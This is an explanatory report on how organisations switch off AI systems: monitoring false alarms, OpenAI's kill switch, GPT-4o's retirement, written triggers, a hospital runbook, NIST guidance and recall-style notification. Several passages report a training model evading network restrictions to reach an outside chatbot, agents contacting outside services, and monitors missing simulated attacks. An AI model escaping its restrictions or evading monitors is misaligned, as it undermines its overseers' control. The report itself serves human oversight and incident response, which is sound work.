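Whether such a rule is practical depends on the number of false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory's monitoring software checks 100,000 runs a week, two of which are dangerous. It flags both, but it also flags one in every 2,500 harmless runs, which adds 40 false alarms. Only two of its 42 alarms are real, even though it classifies 99.96% of harmless runs correctly.

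Within half an hour, staff can rule out 30 of the false alarms and confirm one of the real ones. Eleven alarms remain unclear, of which ten are false and one is real.

| | Stop only if the alarm proves real | Stop unless the alarm proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs stopped | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Harmless runs stopped | 0 | 10 |

If each unnecessary stop costs $20,000 in lost computing and staff time, the stricter rule costs an extra $200,000 a week and stops one more dangerous run. The stricter rule is worthwhile if letting such a run continue would do more than $200,000 of harm on average.

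An unclear alarm in this example has about a 9% chance of being real. The lender in the earlier example should stop when that chance is above about 7% if it has a working off switch, but only above about 23% if stopping requires a software release. So the same rule can be right for a laboratory that can pause a run and resume it later, but wrong for a company whose only way of stopping is risky.

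If the software wrongly flags one harmless run in 250, the laboratory gets 402 alarms a week, or about 57 a day. One team working around the clock can investigate at most 48 a day at half an hour each, so some runs would stop without anyone having looked at them. Staff trying to keep up would be tempted to declare alarms false after a glance. If they wrongly dismissed one of the two real alarms, the rule would stop no more of the dangerous runs than the old approach did, and it would still interrupt many harmless ones.

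### The rule in practice on 20 September

OpenAI had to apply its procedure to a real incident about a month after publishing it. On Sunday 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It received its first outside reply at 9:50, according to Infobae. The monitoring software raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. If the procedure's half-hour limit began then, staff had until 10:35 to either show that the alarm was false or pause the run. They stopped it manually at 12:34, about two hours after that deadline.

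Software should have stopped the run without staff having to act, but it did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The staff could have concluded that the mechanism had broken, but some apparently wondered whether the lack of a stop meant that the run was acceptable. Adding an automatic stop had made their decision harder, because they now had to work out what it meant when the stop did not trigger.

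Infobae concludes that a way to stop the run already existed and that the delay came from deciding to use it. OpenAI's mention of confusion supports this, although the published times don't show how the two and a half hours were split between deciding to stop the run and stopping it. A sentence in the procedure could have removed the confusion by telling staff to stop the run by hand if the automatic stop failed and ask why later.

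The delay did little damage. The model first asked for the capital of France as a test, then sent 18 more questions. OpenAI considered the incident much less serious than the earlier ones, but it still suspended evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. This was its second pause in less than three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

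The later investigation found that OpenAI had misjudged some real alarms, which is a problem for any rule that depends on recognising false ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that its software had underrated the severity of some. OpenAI had also misread some alerts as failed attempts because the agents had not obtained the information they were seeking, although their requests had gone out. Under the 30-minute rule, someone who makes that error can in good faith declare a real alarm false and leave the run going.

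In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a control for its research systems. Each research job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. Monitoring software can order a stop itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a stop order cuts off the job's output within 35 seconds at most. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused, although The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that at first this applied only to research on the most advanced models. Models that serve customers run on more centralised systems, which OpenAI could already take down.

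CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* counts the 35 seconds from when the order arrives. If staff in the September case had still spent two hours in doubt, Control Room would have stopped the run two hours and 35 seconds after the alert. It avoids most of that delay only if software gives the order or the people on duty are ready to give it.

### GPT-4o and the people who depended on it

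OpenAI could pause its research runs without taking anything away from the public. Switching off a popular product is harder, even when there is no hurry. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, partly to spare people from choosing between models, and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, was surprised that there was no transition period. An account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and its existing conversations opened in the new model. Companies that used GPT-4o through the API kept access to it.

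Many users were furious at GPT-4o's removal. One wrote in a Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others relied on it for creative writing and role play. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

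OpenAI (2026) explained its reasons five months later, on 29 January 2026. Some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. In the same announcement, OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT for 13 February, arguing that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time it went ahead with the retirement, though the model remained available through the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

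A small percentage of users can still be a great many people. Willison put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in August 2025. One in a thousand of them would be 700,000 people, although fewer on any one day. A petition to keep GPT-4o had almost 21,000 signatures, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*. Some users had started building their own versions before the retirement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

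Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the August removal. Over 33% described the model as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion*. People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users, so the percentages are a poor guide to how ordinary users feel. Still, they suggest that some people would experience a shutdown as a personal loss.

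Those people may also be the ones most at risk from the model. Shortly before the removal, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarises, said that a model should be more careful with people who lean on it for life advice, but that taking it away without warning could hurt them too. Leaving the model on and switching it off can harm some of the same people, so a provider can't simply weigh one group's interests against another's.

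The episode is weak evidence of how a company would act in an emergency. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, and restored it because customers preferred it. It might have refused if the model had been dangerous. But an executive who has watched customers reverse a planned removal in a day will expect at least as much anger over an unplanned one, and may have only an unclear alarm to justify it. That is a good reason to wait for stronger evidence, but waiting can leave a dangerous system running.

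A gradual withdrawal disrupts users less. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets organisations keep some older models for a limited transition period. Providers can offer this when they retire a model for convenience. When a model has a dangerous fault, a transition period would prolong the harm, so customers need to know beforehand that a safety shutdown may come without one.

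### Triggers written in advance

A company can reduce hesitation by deciding before an incident what will justify a shutdown. A written trigger names an event, an action and the person who must take it. For the parcel assistant it might read: "After two abusive replies in an hour, or one reply that reveals another customer's address, the person on duty switches the assistant off and then phones the manager." Managers can debate the numbers when nobody has to defend a launch or explain an outage, so that during an incident the person on duty only has to check whether the event has happened.

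A trigger also makes a failure to act visible. Anyone with the timeline of 20 September can work out that OpenAI let the run continue about two hours too long. The decision of 27 June is much harder to judge, because no comparable rule had been published.

OpenAI is writing triggers for responding to misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. Each level of severity will have its own response, and OpenAI intends to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system and approve its return.

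That list closely resembles a description of what happened in July, which illustrates the main weakness of triggers. People write them from the harms they already know. In April 2025 no trigger would have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it. Even a known harm can escape detection. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. These attacks were specially designed, so the results don't give a rate for ordinary faults, but a company that shut its system down only when its monitoring raised an alarm would have missed many of them.

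For this reason, triggers should set only a minimum. The person on duty also needs permission to stop the system for a reason that nobody listed, and protection if that reason turns out to be wrong. This will lead to some additional unnecessary stops, and too many of them will make staff ignore alarms. After twenty false alarms in a row, people will expect the next one to be false, much as Knight Capital's staff left 97 error messages unread. A company can count how many stops each trigger causes and how many were justified, then adjust the triggers that are nearly always wrong. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

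A company can also change its triggers, or decide that they don't apply. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several safety experts argued in July 2026 that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause their development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds, and an internal group assesses models against them and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. In August OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework. The changes it described mostly add safeguards, and rules do need revising to stay current. But a company that sets the limit, judges whether a model has crossed it and may change it afterwards can always find a way to continue, unless someone outside the company has the power to object.

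Breaking a precise promise is harder to hide. Altman promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o without specifying how much, and OpenAI eventually gave users 15 days. The company can call that plenty, though users who had built their work around the model can disagree. If he had promised 90 days, OpenAI would clearly have broken the promise.

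## The runbook for a single system

A runbook for a single system lists which command the person on duty should run to switch it off, on which machine, and who will do the system's work afterwards. She needs these details in addition to the trigger, which defines when to switch the system off. The details differ between systems even within one organisation, so a general incident policy cannot provide them.

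A hospital, for example, might use AI in three places:

| | Assistant on the website | Tool that drafts doctors' notes | Model that ranks referrals by urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | A setting on the web server | The provider's administration page | A command on the hospital's own server |
| Owner | Communications office | Medical records department | Clinical safety officer |
| Fallback | The switchboard | Doctors type their own notes | Nurses read each referral letter |
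| People affected | Visitors to the website | Doctors on shift | Waiting patients, most of whom don't know the model exists |

A policy of "disable the affected system promptly and inform those affected" fits all three but is little help with any of them, and it could be dangerous. Staff can safely switch off the website assistant first and warn the switchboard later. If they switched off the ranking model before warning anyone, urgent letters would pile up unread in an unsorted list.

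The hospital still needs a general policy for matters common to all its systems, such as who reports incidents to regulators and who speaks to the press. Experts also see value in incident response playbooks. *AI Security Priorities*, which had more than 20 contributors from industry, government and research, ranked them third for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important priorities. The paper argues that existing response plans handle leaks of private data reasonably well, but that organisations have no established way to detect and repair AI-specific problems such as tampering with a model. The ranking reflects opinion, and nobody has measured how much time a playbook saves.

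### What a runbook contains

| Item | Why the person on duty needs it |
|---|---|
| Triggers | One bad result looks like an isolated mistake, which she would otherwise leave for the day shift |
| Who may act | She would otherwise phone managers until one of them woke up |
| Exact commands, and where to run them | She may never have worked on this system, and a command that works on one machine may fail on another |
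| Partial measures, in order | A smaller measure disrupts less, but without a set order and a limit she could spend an hour trying small measures while the harm continues |
| Fallback | The work keeps arriving after the system stops |
| Evidence to preserve | Switching off or restarting a system can erase the records of whom it harmed |
| Messages | Clear wording is hard to write in a hurry, and a vague message brings phone calls she has no time to answer |
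| A check that the system is off | A command can succeed on one copy and leave another running |
| Conditions for turning it on again | People who miss the system will press for its return, perhaps before anyone knows what went wrong |

The runbook should fit on about one page, because she will be reading it for the first time while somebody waits on the phone. Background on how the model works belongs in another document. The hospital should also keep a printed copy, because a network failure could make the runbook inaccessible, as one did with Facebook's repair tools.

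### A runbook for the referral model

The hospital in this example and all its figures are invented. General practitioners (GPs) send it letters about patients who need a specialist. Software converts each letter to text, and the model uses the text to mark the letter red (a doctor should see it now), amber (within two weeks) or green (routine). A red mark pages the doctor on call. All other letters wait for the booking office, which is open on weekdays from 8 am to 6 pm. The hospital receives 24 letters an hour when the office is open and three an hour when it is closed. The eye clinic across the road runs its own copy of the model.

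Referral-ranking model: how to switch it off. Owner: clinical safety officer. Last tried: 6 September.

1. When to act: at night or at a weekend, after one urgent letter with a green mark. During office hours, after two within 24 hours. At any time, after 12 hours without a red mark.
2. Who may act: the duty systems engineer, alone and without approval. If she doesn't answer within 5 minutes, phone the regional IT centre on 4410, whose duty engineer has the same authority.
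3. Start the fallback: phone the night nurse coordinator on 2200. Ask her to read every new letter from the original attachment and to page the doctor on call about urgent ones. If she cannot start within 10 minutes, ask the medical registrar on 2301.
4. Save the evidence (3 minutes): on machine OPS-2, run `ranker export --hours 72`. Switching off deletes the marks on waiting letters. If the export fails, photograph the waiting list and go on.
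5. Partial measure: use this only if you know of at least three wrong marks and all are from one clinic. On OPS-2, run `ranker mode manual --clinic NAME`. If another clinic reports a wrong mark, go to step 6 at once.
6. Switch off everywhere: run `ranker mode manual --all` on OPS-2, then on EYE-1 for the eye clinic. If either fails, disable the account "ranker" on the patient-records administration page.
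7. Check: send the letter "Test Patient 9" to both sites. It must appear on the nurses' list within 2 minutes, without a colour.
8. Messages: text the doctors on call and the out-of-hours GP service: "Referral colours are off. Phone 2200 about any patient who cannot wait." By 7 am, tell the clinical safety officer (2410) and the head of the booking office (2450), who arranges two nurses to read letters during office hours.
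9. Look back: the nurse coordinator calls in a second nurse to reread all letters since the last entry in the change log, starting with the green ones.
10. Turning it on again: the clinical safety officer and the head of systems decide together. They must know the cause, see the model mark 200 old letters and all the failed ones correctly, and wait until the nurses have cleared the backlog.

### Two o'clock on a Sunday morning

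At 2:00 am on Sunday, a doctor in the emergency department phones the duty systems engineer, who joined the hospital three weeks ago and has never worked on the model. A patient has come in unable to move her legs. Her GP sent an urgent letter at 9:40 on Saturday evening, and the model marked it green.

By 2:04 the engineer has the runbook open. Under its rules, one wrong mark at a weekend is enough reason to act. Without that rule, she might reasonably have treated the mark as a single mistake and left a note for Monday. She also knows she needs no approval. Otherwise she would have tried to reach the clinical safety officer, who is asleep, and the hospital could have lost as much time as the parcel company did while looking for a manager.

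The engineer phones the nurse coordinator at 2:05, and by 2:09 the coordinator is reading new letters. If the engineer had switched the model off first, an urgent letter that arrived before the coordinator started reading would have paged nobody. The export runs from 2:10 to 2:13. Without it, the hospital would have lost its record of which waiting patients had green marks.

She knows of only one wrong mark, so she doesn't use the partial measure. Without the condition about three wrong marks, she might have switched off only the spinal clinic's rankings, because the patient's letter belonged there. At 2:15 she runs both commands on the machines named in the runbook. They would have failed on her own laptop, and she might have concluded that the switch was broken.

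Both commands report success. At 2:17 the test letter appears without a colour at the main site but with an amber mark at the eye clinic. The clinic's copy accepted the command but needs a restart for it to take effect. The engineer disables the model's account instead, sends a second test letter and sees it arrive without a colour at 2:23. The time to disable is 23 minutes. If the runbook had ended with the commands, she would have gone back to bed at 2:15 with the clinic's copy still running.

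She sends the messages at 2:25. The last entry in the change log is an update to the text converter at 6 pm on Friday, 32 hours earlier. At three letters an hour, 96 letters have come in since, and a practised nurse needs about five minutes for each, or eight hours for all of them. About 60 have green marks. These are the most dangerous group, and the second nurse can finish them in five hours. On Monday engineers find that the update had made the converter drop everything after the first page of each letter, including the patient's symptoms, which her GP had described on page two.

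The trigger requires more mistakes during office hours because even a model that is working normally makes some. Suppose the hospital gets 200 urgent letters a week and the model normally marks one in 500 of them green, which is one mistake every two and a half weeks. Switching the model off after each mistake would be tolerable at night, when reading by hand takes little of one nurse's time, but would take too much staff time on a busy Monday.

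### What the published guidance leaves open

NIST, the US standards institute, released its *AI Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use in January 2023 and is now revising it. Two of the framework's numbered outcomes concern shutdown. GOVERN 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely, without adding risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. MANAGE 2.4 calls for ways to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so.

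NIST's *Manage*, part of an online playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests eight actions under MANAGE 2.4. An organisation should regularly review its backup systems and the thresholds at which it will bypass or deactivate a system. It should work out what else a shutdown would affect, and preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review. Afterwards it should look for the root cause and set criteria for redeployment. A hospital that did all this would have most of the headings in the example above, but it might lack a check that the system is off, which is not among the eight actions.

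AI 600-1, NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI, gives more detail about communication. Its suggested plan for a deactivation covers the reasons, workarounds, removal of users' access, alternative processes and contact information. The document, published about a year before the protests over GPT-4o, also suggests considering users' emotional entanglement with a system before decommissioning it. The hospital might buy its model from a provider, and for such contracts NIST suggests agreeing on response times and the availability of critical support, which would matter if the provider's helpline were closed on Sundays.

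The advice on authority is less helpful for an incident at 2 am. Once an incident meets the criteria for deactivation, NIST suggests escalating it to the organisation's "risk management authority", but does not specify whether the person on duty may switch the system off before that authority answers. If she has to wait, the hospital has the same problem as the parcel company, even though it followed the guidance.

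In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt the framework mainly for developers of the largest models. They treat the MANAGE 2.4 outcome as part of the minimum that such a developer should do, and give the most concrete example in any of these documents. A developer could keep its large training runs in a few known data centres and set up a direct line to the cloud company, whose staff would physically shut down the machines on request. Few deployers could use this procedure. A hospital that rents part of a shared machine, for example, can hardly have that machine switched off. But the example includes what a runbook needs, which is whom to call and what that person will do.

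For the MANAGE 2.4 outcome, none of the three documents sets a time limit, an order for partial measures or the number of people a fallback requires. NIST describes its playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and national guidance can't include a hospital's phone numbers. But it could recommend that every organisation write down a maximum time to disable each system and which role may act alone. A hospital could now adopt every suggestion and still produce a policy with none of the details the engineer needed.

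### Fallbacks that fail when staff need them

The number of people a manual fallback needs is easy to work out:

staff needed = cases per hour × minutes per case ÷ 60

The hospital needs a quarter of one nurse's time on Sunday night (3 × 5 ÷ 60), but two full-time nurses at 8 am on Monday (24 × 5 ÷ 60). A fallback that works in the first hours can therefore fail on the next working day, so the runbook includes a call to the head of the booking office. AI 600-1 recommends testing fallbacks and notes that they may be manual, but a test on a quiet night would not reveal this problem.

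The calculation also assumes that nurses still read letters as quickly as they did before the hospital bought the model. If they haven't done it for two years, each letter might take nine minutes, and Monday would require four nurses (3.6, rounded up). Nurses who are out of practice may also miss a dangerous symptom in a long letter, even if they read quickly, and that is harder to notice than slowness.

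In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls this loss of skill "capability debris" and proposes a simple test: whether staff could do the task competently today without the system. Error rates when people work by hand would be good evidence. Frimpong bases the claim that skills fade on older automation research, beginning with Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that people who no longer do the routine work are badly prepared to take over when the machine fails. The reasoning applies just as well to a model that ranks letters, but the studies are older than today's language models and can't show how quickly nurses lose this particular skill.

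Regular practice is the obvious remedy. If ten nurses each read 20 letters a week, they spend about 17 hours in total. They should mark each letter before they see the model's colour, because people tend to trust a machine's answer even when it is wrong. This also gives the hospital an independent check on the model. If one letter in eight is urgent, the 200 letters include 25 urgent ones. If a fault makes the model mark a tenth of urgent letters green, the nurses have a 93% chance of coming across at least one such mistake within a week. That is too slow to be the hospital's only warning, but the practice would be worth the nurses' time anyway.

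A substitute model may have the same fault as the model it replaces, although it needs no practice and can easily handle Monday's letters. In the example, the text converter dropped every page after the first, so an older version of the ranking model would have received the same incomplete text and made the same mistake, as would a model from another company or a simple rule that looks for words such as "paralysis". Only the nurses would have seen page two, because the runbook's instructions were to open the original attachment.

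Two models can also share a weakness because they derive from the same base model or were trained on similar data. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures as a factor that can make harm from a general-purpose model severe. They also advise developers to track security vulnerabilities found in other companies' models, since these may transfer to their own.

Ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal a shared fault. A substitute that normally misses one urgent letter in 100 might miss nearly all of the letters that the first model got wrong. Staff should run the substitute on those letters before relying on it, which takes minutes if they saved the evidence. If it gets them right, it may be a good choice, particularly when the fault lies in one version of a model or when the provider has an outage. It must still handle the extra load, as Claude Opus 4.8 presumably did when Fable went offline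 in June.

If the hospital has too few nurses and no substitute it trusts, it can ask GPs to phone about urgent patients, as the prepared message does. The GP has seen the patient, so this is probably better than reading letters in order of arrival. But GPs who miss the message will assume the letter was enough.

### What remains after the shutdown

Switching off the ranking model does not help the patients it has already marked green. Those labels are an example of what Frimpong calls "AI debris", the institutional, social and technical effects of an AI system that persist after people stop using it. The paper distinguishes six kinds, and the last column applies them to the hospital.

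| Kind of debris | What persists | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Loss of trust in the organisation | GPs phone about every patient because they no longer trust the hospital to sort letters |
| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | The hospital, the model's provider and the converter's supplier each expect the others to trace the patients |
| Capability | Loss of skill | Nurses need nine minutes for a letter instead of five |
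| Data | Wrong results in the records | Green marks stay in patients' files, and engineers later train a new model on them |
| Procedural | Routines that assume the system is there | The booking office still fills its appointments by colour |
| Equity | Harm to particular people | Patients with a wrong green mark are still waiting |

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the paper's strongest example. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag possibly fraudulent benefit applications, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. About 26,000 families were wrongly accused, according to the parliamentary inquiry that Frimpong cites, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Switching off the system could not return the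 money, and a record of every decision it had influenced would have been the natural starting point for repaying families.

Frimpong's other case is much weaker evidence. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool after finding that it had learned to prefer men, but no independent account shows whether the tool went on influencing recruiters. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting effect is an inference.

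Frimpong proposes a 13-step withdrawal protocol to deal with debris, each step with documents that an auditor could inspect. The organisation first defines what triggers a withdrawal, then archives the system's outputs and decision logs and records its purpose. It reviews incidents and near misses, checks its own data and routines for lasting effects, and assesses staff skills, public trust and fairness. It then gives the people affected a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risk, makes corrections, informs the public and records the lessons.

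The hospital's runbook covers the urgent beginning of the protocol. Its export command, for instance, does part of what the protocol calls freezing the decision footprint. The rest of the protocol could take months and needs its own plan. One problem is that the protocol puts redress at step 8 and corrective action at step 10, after several audits. In a hospital, somebody has to reread the green letters that same night, long before anyone audits the booking office's routines.

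Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol. The two cases illustrate the problem, but neither organisation used the protocol, so there is no evidence yet that following it reduces harm or that an ordinary organisation could complete all 13 steps. Frimpong also doubts that many organisations would use it voluntarily, because it asks them to document their own failures and name who is responsible, which is the evidence an opponent would want in court. Frimpong expects wider use only if regulators or large customers require it and those who report honestly get some legal protection, as in aviation.

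### Keeping a runbook current

Engineers often object that runbooks go out of date, and this can happen quickly. The hospital's runbook depends on phone numbers, machine names, commands and an account name. Suppose there are 12 such details and each has a 3% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are still right is 69% after one month and 11% after six. A single wrong detail can delay the engineer by several minutes, and a command that now does something else could cause a second incident.

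NIST suggests regularly reviewing bypass procedures, incident thresholds and response plans, but gives no interval. An annual review would be too rare for the hospital. Reducing the number of details helps more. Engineers can put all the commands into one script, and the switchboard can forward a single number to whoever is on duty. With four details instead of 12, the chance that all of them are still correct after six months rises to 48%, and with a monthly check it never falls below about 89%.

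The people who change the system are best placed to update the runbook. Before approving any change to the model, its machines or its account, a team can require the engineer to update the runbook or confirm that it is still correct. This check will miss changes that don't involve an engineer, such as a nurse coordinator's new phone number. Somebody therefore has to try the runbook now and then and write the date of the latest attempt at the top, so that the person on duty knows how far to trust it.

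An old runbook is usually better than none. If the eye clinic's machine has a new name, the engineer at least knows from the runbook that the clinic has its own copy of the system and can look for it.

### Organisations with hundreds of systems

A large hospital group, which might have 300 AI systems, can decide how much to write in each runbook according to how much harm the system could do before the next working day. Writing full runbooks for all 300, at two working days each, would take 600 working days. Few organisations would pay for that, and most of the runbooks would be out of date before the last one was finished.

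Suppose 15 systems could seriously hurt someone in that time, and each gets a full runbook. Another 85 run on a common platform with the same off switch, so they can share one set of commands. Each of these needs only a short card listing its triggers, owner, fallback and the people affected, which takes about two hours to write. For the remaining 200, such as tools that summarise meetings, ten minutes each is enough to record an owner and where to turn the tool off. The total is about 55 working days, less than a tenth of the original estimate.

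NIST's AI 600-1 provides some of the groundwork by suggesting that organisations keep an inventory of their generative AI systems and define risk tiers. The factors for setting the tiers include dependencies between a system and other IT or data systems. Organisations can also define exemptions from the inventory for generative AI embedded in other software. Those exemptions need care, because a system missing from the inventory won't get even the ten-minute entry.

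The group should give a system at least the tier of the most dangerous system that depends on it, because dependencies are easy to underestimate. The hospital's text converter only turns letters into text, so on its own it would almost certainly have been placed in the lowest tier or left out as ordinary software. But the ranking model reads the converter's output, and the converter's fault sent a patient's letter to the bottom of the list.

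## Finding every copy and telling everyone who depends on it

OpenAI overlooked one checkpoint when it shut down its research model's family in July 2026. To shut down every copy, an operator needs a complete list of what is running.

Stored copies matter too, because anyone who can read the files can start the model again. OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

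### What an inventory records

An inventory is the maintained record of every copy of a system and every use of it, with enough detail for somebody to stop each one. The laboratory behind the parcel assistant would need these entries:

| Entry | What to record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The exact weights behind each model name, with dates | Staff stop "latest", which by then points to a different version |
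| Derived and fine-tuned models | Which model each one came from | A customer's fine-tuned version keeps running with the same fault |
| Regions | Every data centre that serves the model | One region keeps answering |
| Resellers | Who else supplies the model, and who there can close it | The laboratory closes its own endpoint and the cloud company's stays open |
| Scheduled jobs | What runs, when, and who owns it | A monthly job is idle during the final check and starts again later |
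| Embedded uses | Products that call the model under another name | Staff search for the model's name and don't find them |
| Stored copies | Where the files are and who can read them | An engineer restores a backup and the model comes back |

Derived models are easy to miss because they usually have their own names. Suppose the laboratory has fine-tuned its base model for four customers, then made three compressed versions of each fine-tuned model to run on cheaper machines. It now has 17 models, and a search for the base model's name finds only one. If every entry records the model's parent, staff can list the other 16 in seconds. They still have to decide which ones to stop, because further training may have removed the fault or left it in place.

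Scheduled jobs mostly cause trouble when staff check that everything is off. If the parcel company has a program that sends the month's complaints to the model on the first of each month, staff who check on the 12th will find nothing running. Revoking the job's credential would stop the next run even if nobody remembered the job. A switch that shuts off many programs at once can make up for a poor inventory, as long as every copy depends on it. Closing an endpoint also cuts off every program that calls it, listed or not, so the provider needs the inventory mainly to predict who will lose service.

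Staff who look for copies by watching traffic will tend to miss those that get few requests, such as the checkpoint OpenAI found last. A copy that gets one request a day, at a random time, has about a 4% chance of showing up in an hour of monitoring. Searching machines for loaded model files finds both busy and idle copies, but only on the machines that staff think to search.

Comparing two lists of copies gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed. Suppose deployment records list 40 copies, and an independent search of the machines finds 30, of which 24 are also in the records. The records contain 80% of the copies that the search found. If they also contain 80% of all copies, the total is 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). Together the two lists contain 46, so about four copies are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, because an experiment that someone forgot to record may also be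 on a machine that nobody searches. Invoices are a useful third source, since a forgotten experiment usually still generates computing bills.

### Who belongs on the notification list

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of food, medicines and medical devices, which also pass through several companies on their way to users. FDA's *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) recommends identifying a recall contact at each customer, so that the notice reaches the right person. It also recommends telling both the place that received the goods, where staff can remove them, and the buyer, who may have to pass the notice on. For an AI laboratory, the equivalents are the engineer whose software calls the model and the account holder who pays for it. They may work for different companies, for instance when the parcel company has hired an agency to build its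 assistant.

A provider's notification list would normally cover five groups:

- Direct customers, with an engineer and an account holder for each.
- Cloud resellers and gateway companies, with one contact who can close the model on their platform and another who can reach their customers.
- The customers of those companies. The provider often doesn't know who they are, so the reseller has to keep this part of the list.
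- Affected people, such as patients whose letters a model has ranked. Many have never used the system, and usually only the deployer can identify them.
- Authorities, with numbers that somebody answers at night.

Resellers may not want to show their customer lists to a provider that competes for the same customers. Product recalls avoid this problem with a "sub-recall", in which each company notifies its own customers. The FDA suggests that the original firm write the letter for resellers to send, so that the wording stays accurate. The firm should also give resellers the first and last dates it distributed the product, to help them work out which customers have it.

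Governments could require cloud companies to keep such records. *Beyond Training* discusses proposals for cloud companies to act as record-keepers for AI. It notes that this is harder for models in use than for training, because the requests are small, numerous and often generated by software. It also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy. But a notification list needs only the account, the model version and a contact, so a reseller can keep one without reading anybody's prompts.

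The FDA advises against notifying every customer when a company can quickly and accurately identify who has the faulty version, because many customers receive hundreds of irrelevant recall notices a year and stop paying attention. Notifying everyone is simpler, though, and is still the better choice if the fault is dangerous and identifying the affected customers would take a day.

Contacts also go out of date. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found that the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. A quarter of the recalls came after roughly three years or more. If 2% of contacts stop working each month, 74% still work after 15 months and 48% after three years. A laboratory could require customers to confirm their contacts whenever they renew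 a contract or ask for a new key, when they have a reason to respond promptly.

### Three tiers of contacts

Each time one company has to pass a notice to the next, some of the people who need it don't get it. Suppose a laboratory supplies a model through 10 resellers, each with 100 business customers, and each of those businesses has 50 final users. Nine out of ten contacts work at every tier, and everyone who gets the notice passes it on.

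| Tier | Total | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Resellers | 10 | 9 |
| Businesses | 1,000 | 810 |
| Final users | 50,000 | 36,450 |

Even if a notice gets through 90% of the time at each of three tiers, it reaches only 73% of the final users (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With a fourth tier, it would reach 66%.

The laboratory should first try to reach the missing reseller, because one successful phone call there brings the notice to about 4,050 more users, compared with 45 for a call to a missing business. Keeping two contacts for each account also helps. If each contact fails independently one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, and the notice reaches 97% of users. In practice the gain will be smaller, because two addresses at the same company can fail together, for instance when another firm buys the company and closes its e-mail system.

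Real resellers also differ greatly in size. If one of the ten serves most of the users, the result depends mainly on whether that one contact works, so it could be well above or below the 73% average.

The effect on the 13,550 users who hear nothing depends on where the model runs. If it runs only at endpoints that the laboratory or its resellers can close, closing them turns the model off, but these users lose access without warning. If the businesses run their own copies, those that miss the notice keep using the faulty model.

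### What the message must contain

The FDA's rules on wording recall notices apply well to AI. *Recall communications*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), describes a brief message that identifies the product exactly, explains the reason for the recall and the hazard, gives specific instructions, and offers an easy way to report back, without promotional material or irrelevant qualifications. The FDA's 2020 guidance adds that the notice should be marked "URGENT", specify how far down the distribution chain the recall goes, and avoid milder terms with other legal meanings, such as "market withdrawal". If a provider announces a dangerous fault as a "service update", customers may put off reading the notice.

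An AI notice also has to deal with past outputs, records and the fallback. The laboratory might write:

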